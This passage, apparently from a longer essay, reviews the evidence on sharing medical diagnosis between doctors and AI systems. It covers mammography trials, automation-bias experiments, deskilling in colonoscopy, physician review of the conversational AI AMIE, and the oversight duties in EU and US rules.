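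This works only if the AI's developers know what the doctor has noticed. A doctor who had overlooked the guarding and received the ratio of 1.25 would reach only 48%. Doctors miss different things, so the AI might need to be trained on readings each doctor made before seeing its output. It would also need retraining if doctors stopped looking for whatever it usually found. And an AI built to fill gaps in a doctor's reading could be a poor choice for cases a hospital wants to leave to a machine alone.

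### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The largest tests of delegation in medicine have been in breast screening. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

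Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this system or to two radiologists without AI, then followed them for two years. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts.

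| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the system also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That is about the reduction one would expect from the sorting. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that roughly 90% of the mammograms went to one reader, so each mammogram needed about 1.1 readings on average instead of 2.

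The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the evidence on detection. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but did not establish a reduction.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the hopeful view because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round will provide better evidence. If the AI mainly found cancers earlier, that round should find fewer among the women who had AI-supported reading.

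MASAI delegated less to AI than the chest X-ray analysis recommends. At least one radiologist read each mammogram with AI support, so the trial did not test the AI alone. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, says in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the study does not support replacing professionals. According to the same article, the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

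Still, the readers with AI did better here, unlike the radiologists reading chest X-rays. The marks on the images may be one reason. A radiologist who sees a mark can look again and tell whether they had already considered that spot, which is much harder to do with only a probability.

Germany's PRAIM study kept both readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI. Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI* describes the software's "safety net". If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the AI rates it suspicious, the software highlights the area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

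| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 38.3 | 37.4 |
| Share of women called back who had cancer | 14.9% | 17.9% |

The safety net lets the radiologist form an opinion first and interrupts only when the AI's reading differs. But PRAIM was not randomized, and if radiologists used the AI more often for mammograms that already looked worrying, that would explain some of the extra cancers. Since two people still read each image, any saving in work has to come from faster reading. The researchers quoted in CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* leave interval cancers to later studies.

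A rule based on risk scores may also need adjusting at each hospital. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, the new mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. More evidence will come from a three-year trial of AI tools in England involving nearly 700,000 women, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports.

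### Letting the machine combine the two opinions

In the option closest to PIP, the doctor reports a probability without seeing the AI's, and a machine combines the two. The screening study ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept its three opinions separate, as Edwards would have wanted, but had doctors combine them. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged it, doctors met to decide the case together.

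A machine could combine the doctor's and the AI's judgments with a formula based on past cases. The formula would account for how often this doctor and this AI make the same mistakes, which a doctor can hardly judge for each patient. In the radiology study, such a formula ranked patients more accurately than the AI alone.

The fact-checking study found a smaller gain from combining human and machine judgments. A formula that combined people's answers with GPT-4o's probability was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best delegation rule. The formula was also more accurate than people who judged every statement with AI help, and the researchers conclude that at least 7.7% of those people's errors came from combining evidence badly. But the participants had already seen GPT-4o's probability when they answered, so a fair test of the PIP-like option would use answers they gave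 without it.

The main objection is that doctors may not report what they really think. For example, a doctor might put the probability of a finding at 60%, or odds of 3:2. After allowing for overlap, the AI's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/6, so the combined probability is 20%. If the hospital only follows up patients above 25%, this patient gets no follow-up. A doctor who is worried about a missed disease, or who thinks the machine gives too little weight to clinical experience, can report 80% instead. That raises the combined probability to 40%, so the patient is followed up.

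The machine could learn that a doctor exaggerates and correct for it, but the doctor could then exaggerate more. If the machine applied the same correction to everyone, doctors who report honestly would lose influence. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues consider the reverse, making the AI's probabilities more extreme because people respond to them too little, but warn that the benefit may fade once people notice.

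Hospitals could encourage honest reporting by scoring doctors on how well their reported probabilities match later test results. That is difficult for the many chest conditions that have no definitive test. Neither study tried to measure strategic reporting. The radiologists whose answers went into the formula knew that their answers would not affect anyone's treatment, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

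## Can a doctor catch the machine's errors?

In most hospitals the doctor gives the final diagnosis, whatever the machine's output. The usual justification is that a doctor will notice when the machine is wrong. But a doctor who is good at diagnosis may still miss the machine's errors, because they also have to know when to trust the machine over their own opinion.

### Three jobs called oversight

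People use the word "oversight" for at least three jobs. One is supplying facts the program lacks. Suppose a program gives appendicitis a probability of 65%, but the surgeon knows that the patient's appendix came out ten years ago. To do this job, the doctor needs access to the patient or the records and has to know what information the program received, but doesn't have to be better than the program at weighing evidence.

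Checking the machine's reasoning is harder. Here the doctor has the same facts as the machine and must decide whether its conclusion follows from them. A doctor who is less accurate than the machine overall can still catch its errors, but only by being right in some of the cases the machine gets wrong and being able to tell those cases from the ones where the doctor is mistaken.

Oversight can also mean that someone answers to the patient if the diagnosis is wrong. Signing the report is enough to make a doctor formally responsible, but this is fair only if the doctor has time to look at the case and the authority to change the diagnosis. Because a signature doesn't catch errors, a hospital can have a responsible doctor for every case and still have no working check on the machine.

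### The broken leg

Psychologists were comparing people with formulas before Edwards designed PIP. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as who would do well in training or break parole. In every one, a statistical method did at least as well as informal judgment. Later studies mostly found the same. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes the 1996 preface, where Meehl writes that no more than 5% of 136 studies favored the clinician.

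In one early comparison, an equation predicted much better than psychiatric staff did, even though the "facts" that went into it were rather vague impressions of the kind the staff habitually formed. This arrangement is close to Edwards's division of labor.

Meehl recognized an exception for decisive facts that are too rare for a formula to include. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The missing appendix is a medical example.

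In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions to it. One study they described asked clinicians to detect progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases, and experienced clinicians in 58%. When the clinicians could see the rule's conclusions, their accuracy rose to 75%, which was still lower than if they had copied the rule every time.

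Doctors are likely to make too many exceptions to a program's advice, for several reasons. Every patient is unusual in some way, so a doctor looking for a reason to disagree can usually find one. The formula may already include that reason under another name, as when a surgeon overrides a program because the abdomen is rigid, though the program has counted the guarding. Doctors also get incomplete feedback on their overrides. A surgeon will remember operating against a program's advice and finding an inflamed appendix, but may never hear that a patient sent home against its advice had a burst appendix removed at another hospital two days later.

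### How strong a doubt has to be

The odds form of Bayes's theorem shows when an override is worthwhile. If a machine is right in 90% of cases, the prior odds that it is wrong are 1:9. A doctor's doubt is evidence of an error, and its likelihood ratio is how many times as often the doctor doubts wrong answers as right ones. Suppose the doctor's replacement diagnosis is always right when the machine's is wrong, and all errors are equally harmful. Overriding then prevents more errors than it causes only if the ratio is above 9.

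The table uses invented numbers for a doctor who doubts 50% of the machine's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, so the ratio is 5. This doctor overrides the machine whenever in doubt.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the doctor fixes | Errors the doctor adds | Errors after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 98 | 108 |

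A doctor who improves a mediocre machine makes a good one worse. With the 98% machine, a doubt justifies an override only if its ratio is above 49. A broken leg easily meets that standard. A feeling that the patient looks sicker than expected from the numbers probably doesn't, though it may be a good reason to order another test.

How much doubt a doctor needs before overruling the machine depends on the harm each kind of error would cause. If missing a disease is much worse than a needless scan, ordering a scan after the machine's all-clear can be justified by less doubt than dismissing its warning would require.

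### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Machines that are usually right make few errors to study, so some researchers have planted errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with breast X-rays in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. According to Health Imaging, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI, and some of these categories were wrong.

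Inside Precision Medicine reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and in fewer than 20% when it was wrong. For radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average, the figure fell from 82% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the experienced group was wrong more often than right with wrong suggestions. The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

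A newer mammography study tracked radiologists' eye movements. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. In those cases, they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some of the harm therefore came before they weighed the evidence, because a radiologist who has barely looked at a tumor has little evidence of their own to set against the AI's.

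Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors from several institutions in Pakistan. The doctors should have been unusually well prepared, because all of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

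| Measure | Correct recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages understate the effect of the errors, because three of the cases had none. If performance on those three was unaffected, the reasoning score on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points, and the share of correct leading diagnoses fell by about 37 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

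Half of the recommendations in this group were wrong, far more than a doctor would see from a good model, so participants had more chances to become suspicious than they would in practice. But the trial compared flawed advice with perfect advice, so it can't show whether doctors would be better off without the model.

### Undervaluing a machine and still following its mistakes

These results seem to contradict the evidence that doctors neglect good advice. In Bentegeac and colleagues' study, kidney specialists accepted only about half of the correct suggestions they needed, and radiologists, by the main estimates, gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it would deserve as independent evidence.

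Following a wrong suggestion doesn't prove that someone gives the machine too much weight. Suppose a novice reads mammograms correctly half the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the novice can't tell when it is wrong. The novice's best policy is always to follow the AI. An experiment that looks only at the AI's mistakes would then find the novice wrong in every case, and this sensible policy would look like poor judgment.

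A doctor can follow a machine's mistake even while giving the machine too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of cancer at 60%, or odds of 3:2, and the AI supplies independent evidence against cancer with a likelihood ratio of 1/20. Correct weighing would lower the probability to 7%. A radiologist who gives the AI only half weight divides the odds by about 4.5, the square root of 20, and ends up at 25%. That is still low enough to change the radiologist's answer from "probably cancer" to "probably not", which is an error if the patient does have cancer.

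Averages can also hide opposite errors. Someone who ignores the machine in half of all cases and copies it in the rest may seem, on average, to give it moderate weight, but they will miss good advice in the first half and follow bad advice in the second.

When doctors see the machine's suggestion may matter too. The kidney specialists gave their own answers before seeing GPT-5's, and only once did they abandon a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion while they were assessing the image. This fits Everett and colleagues' suspicion that advice is more persuasive before a doctor has formed an opinion, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

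According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch's proposals include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw probabilities but still combined them badly with their own readings. Feeling accountable may make doctors look more carefully, but it doesn't give them a way to identify which of the machine's answers are wrong.

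### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

A doctor who checks a machine needs to be able to do its job, at least in the cases where it fails. If relying on the machine erodes that skill, the doctor will get worse at catching its errors.

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centers introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided examinations done in about the three months before the AI was introduced with those done in the three months after.

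The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts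 that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

Two other results make a simple loss of skill a less convincing explanation. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the unaided rate before the AI arrived. If the doctors had merely become worse at working alone, one would expect the AI to have made up for it. A change in patients or workload would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so the missed growths seem to have been mostly less serious.

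Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these numbers that trials of colonoscopy AI may overstate its benefit. The trials compare aided with unaided examinations, often by the same doctors. If exposure to the AI has made doctors worse at unaided examinations, part of its apparent benefit comes from that decline. In Poland, aided examinations did 3 points better than unaided ones in the same months, but 3 points worse than unaided ones before the AI was introduced. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the AI having caused the fall in unaided performance.

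In a reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish following a wrong suggestion from "skill reallocation", in which people practice a task less because a tool does it reliably. They consider this harmless if doctors use the freed attention well and hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. They propose measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the AI off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may learn to look for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

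A longer study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed one center for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without AI held steady. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even in the rooms without AI, while weaker ones didn't change.

This study was also observational, and the matching may not have made the groups comparable. The unaided examinations found more invasive cancers, 31 compared with 16. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, and accepts that studies of deskilling have varied too much to support definite conclusions. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, especially among people who never learned to work unaided, but nobody has yet shown that it happens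 to experienced doctors.

### Reviewing an AI's consultation afterwards

In the experiments with wrong advice, doctors used AI while making a diagnosis. A doctor can also review the whole case after the machine has finished, as a senior physician might review a junior's notes. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this with AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025).

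Guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, questions a patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate program checks each message and rewrites any that contain such advice. When the conversation ends, g-AMIE writes up the patient's account, the objective findings, its assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the full transcript, edits the write-up and draft message, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

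The researchers selected the medical conditions, and a clinical-examination laboratory turned them into 60 scenarios for actors playing patients. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants handled the same cases under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians, who had all supervised others, did not know who had conducted each consultation. Independent physicians, who were given each scenario's answer, then rated the diagnoses from before and after the review.

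| Who conducted the consultation | Leading diagnosis right | Review improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 6.7% of cases |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 16.7% of cases |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 20% of cases |

A second AI scored the leading diagnoses. The reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of cases, about three times as often as they made them better. This pattern is expected, because the more accurate the source, the less a reviewer's changes help. Vedadi and colleagues point out that some of it may be regression toward the mean, since the best diagnoses had the most room to get worse.

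Yet Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected details in the notes that the patient hadn't mentioned. The transcript was beside the note, so reviewers only had to compare the two and didn't need to reason better than the machine. All three groups sometimes added such details, and sometimes left out things the patient had said. g-AMIE once overlooked pain in the upper right of the abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

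Reviewing took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on complete consultations by text in an earlier study. But the reviewers had no special training, and they found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes. They also couldn't question or examine the patient, which removed their best chance of finding a decisive fact that g-AMIE had missed. Some of their edits added safety advice or an urgent referral, which a rating of the diagnosis wouldn't measure.

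AMIE has since talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it before urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk or very distressed, but no physician had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Independent raters found no significant difference between the diagnoses of AMIE and the clinic's doctors, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

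None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is reassuring, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnancies and mental health problems. The doctors received AMIE's list before the visit, so neither their diagnoses nor the final ones in the records were independent of it. Reviewing conversations afterwards was meant to save physician time, but having a physician watch each one saves none. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with the US provider Included Health.

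In April 2026, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli introduced Google DeepMind's next project, an "AI co-clinician" that would work under a physician's authority. The Decoder reports that experienced doctors still did better than the AI in simulations, particularly at spotting critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. These are largely ways of gathering evidence, and a doctor who only reads the notes afterwards can't use them.

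### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include diagnostic AI that needs outside approval as a medical device. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its conclusions, and stop it. Another article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

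In the United States, a 2016 law says some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyzes medical images can't qualify, so the review condition matters mostly for programs that work from text and records, including language models.

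The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it has performed. The agency doubts that clinicians have time to review a recommendation independently in an emergency. It is now more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

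### Do these duties match the evidence?

Both sets of rules concern what a doctor is able to do, and neither sets a minimum share of errors that doctors must catch. Participants in Qazi and colleagues' study had taken a course in evaluating AI output, were free to ignore the model and had other resources at hand. They met most of what Article 14 requires of an overseer, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores substantially.

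The right to reverse any conclusion is the unrestricted override that Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned about, and Edwards wanted his commander to use a similar veto seldom, if ever. Article 14 warns overseers about relying too much on a machine, but a doctor who responds by overruling an accurate machine more often will add errors.

The evidence supports the American condition more strongly where it leads developers to show the facts behind a recommendation. A doctor who can see that a program lacked information about an operation, or misread a note, can correct the error without being better at diagnosis than the program. Checking the program's reasoning is less reliable. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did best with step-by-step explanations, but a language model can also argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis.

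There are still good reasons to keep a human check. No program receives every relevant fact, and some of the missing ones are decisive. A system can also fail for many patients at once, for instance after a hospital changes its scanners, and someone who examines patients may be the first to notice. The kidney specialists show that doctors can keep their correct answers when a machine gives bad advice. And if an attack or a breakdown disables the AI, the hospital will need people who can work without it.

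The case against relying on doctors to catch the machine's errors is that they do this worst where people most expect it to work, on plausible errors by a machine that is usually right. In those cases, a doctor with the same facts as the machine has little to rely on except an impression, which must be very reliable to justify an override. A hospital that counts on doctors to catch errors may accept a less accurate machine or put less effort into testing it.

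Making the doctor responsible can weaken the check further. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the computer scientist Allan Tucker imagines an expert who wrongly overrules an AI and has to defend the decision, and suggests that agreeing may feel less risky. That doctor would have a personal reason not to question the diagnoses they sign and are legally responsible for. A hospital can find out whether this is happening by recording the diagnosis before and after each review and comparing both with what the patient turned out to have.
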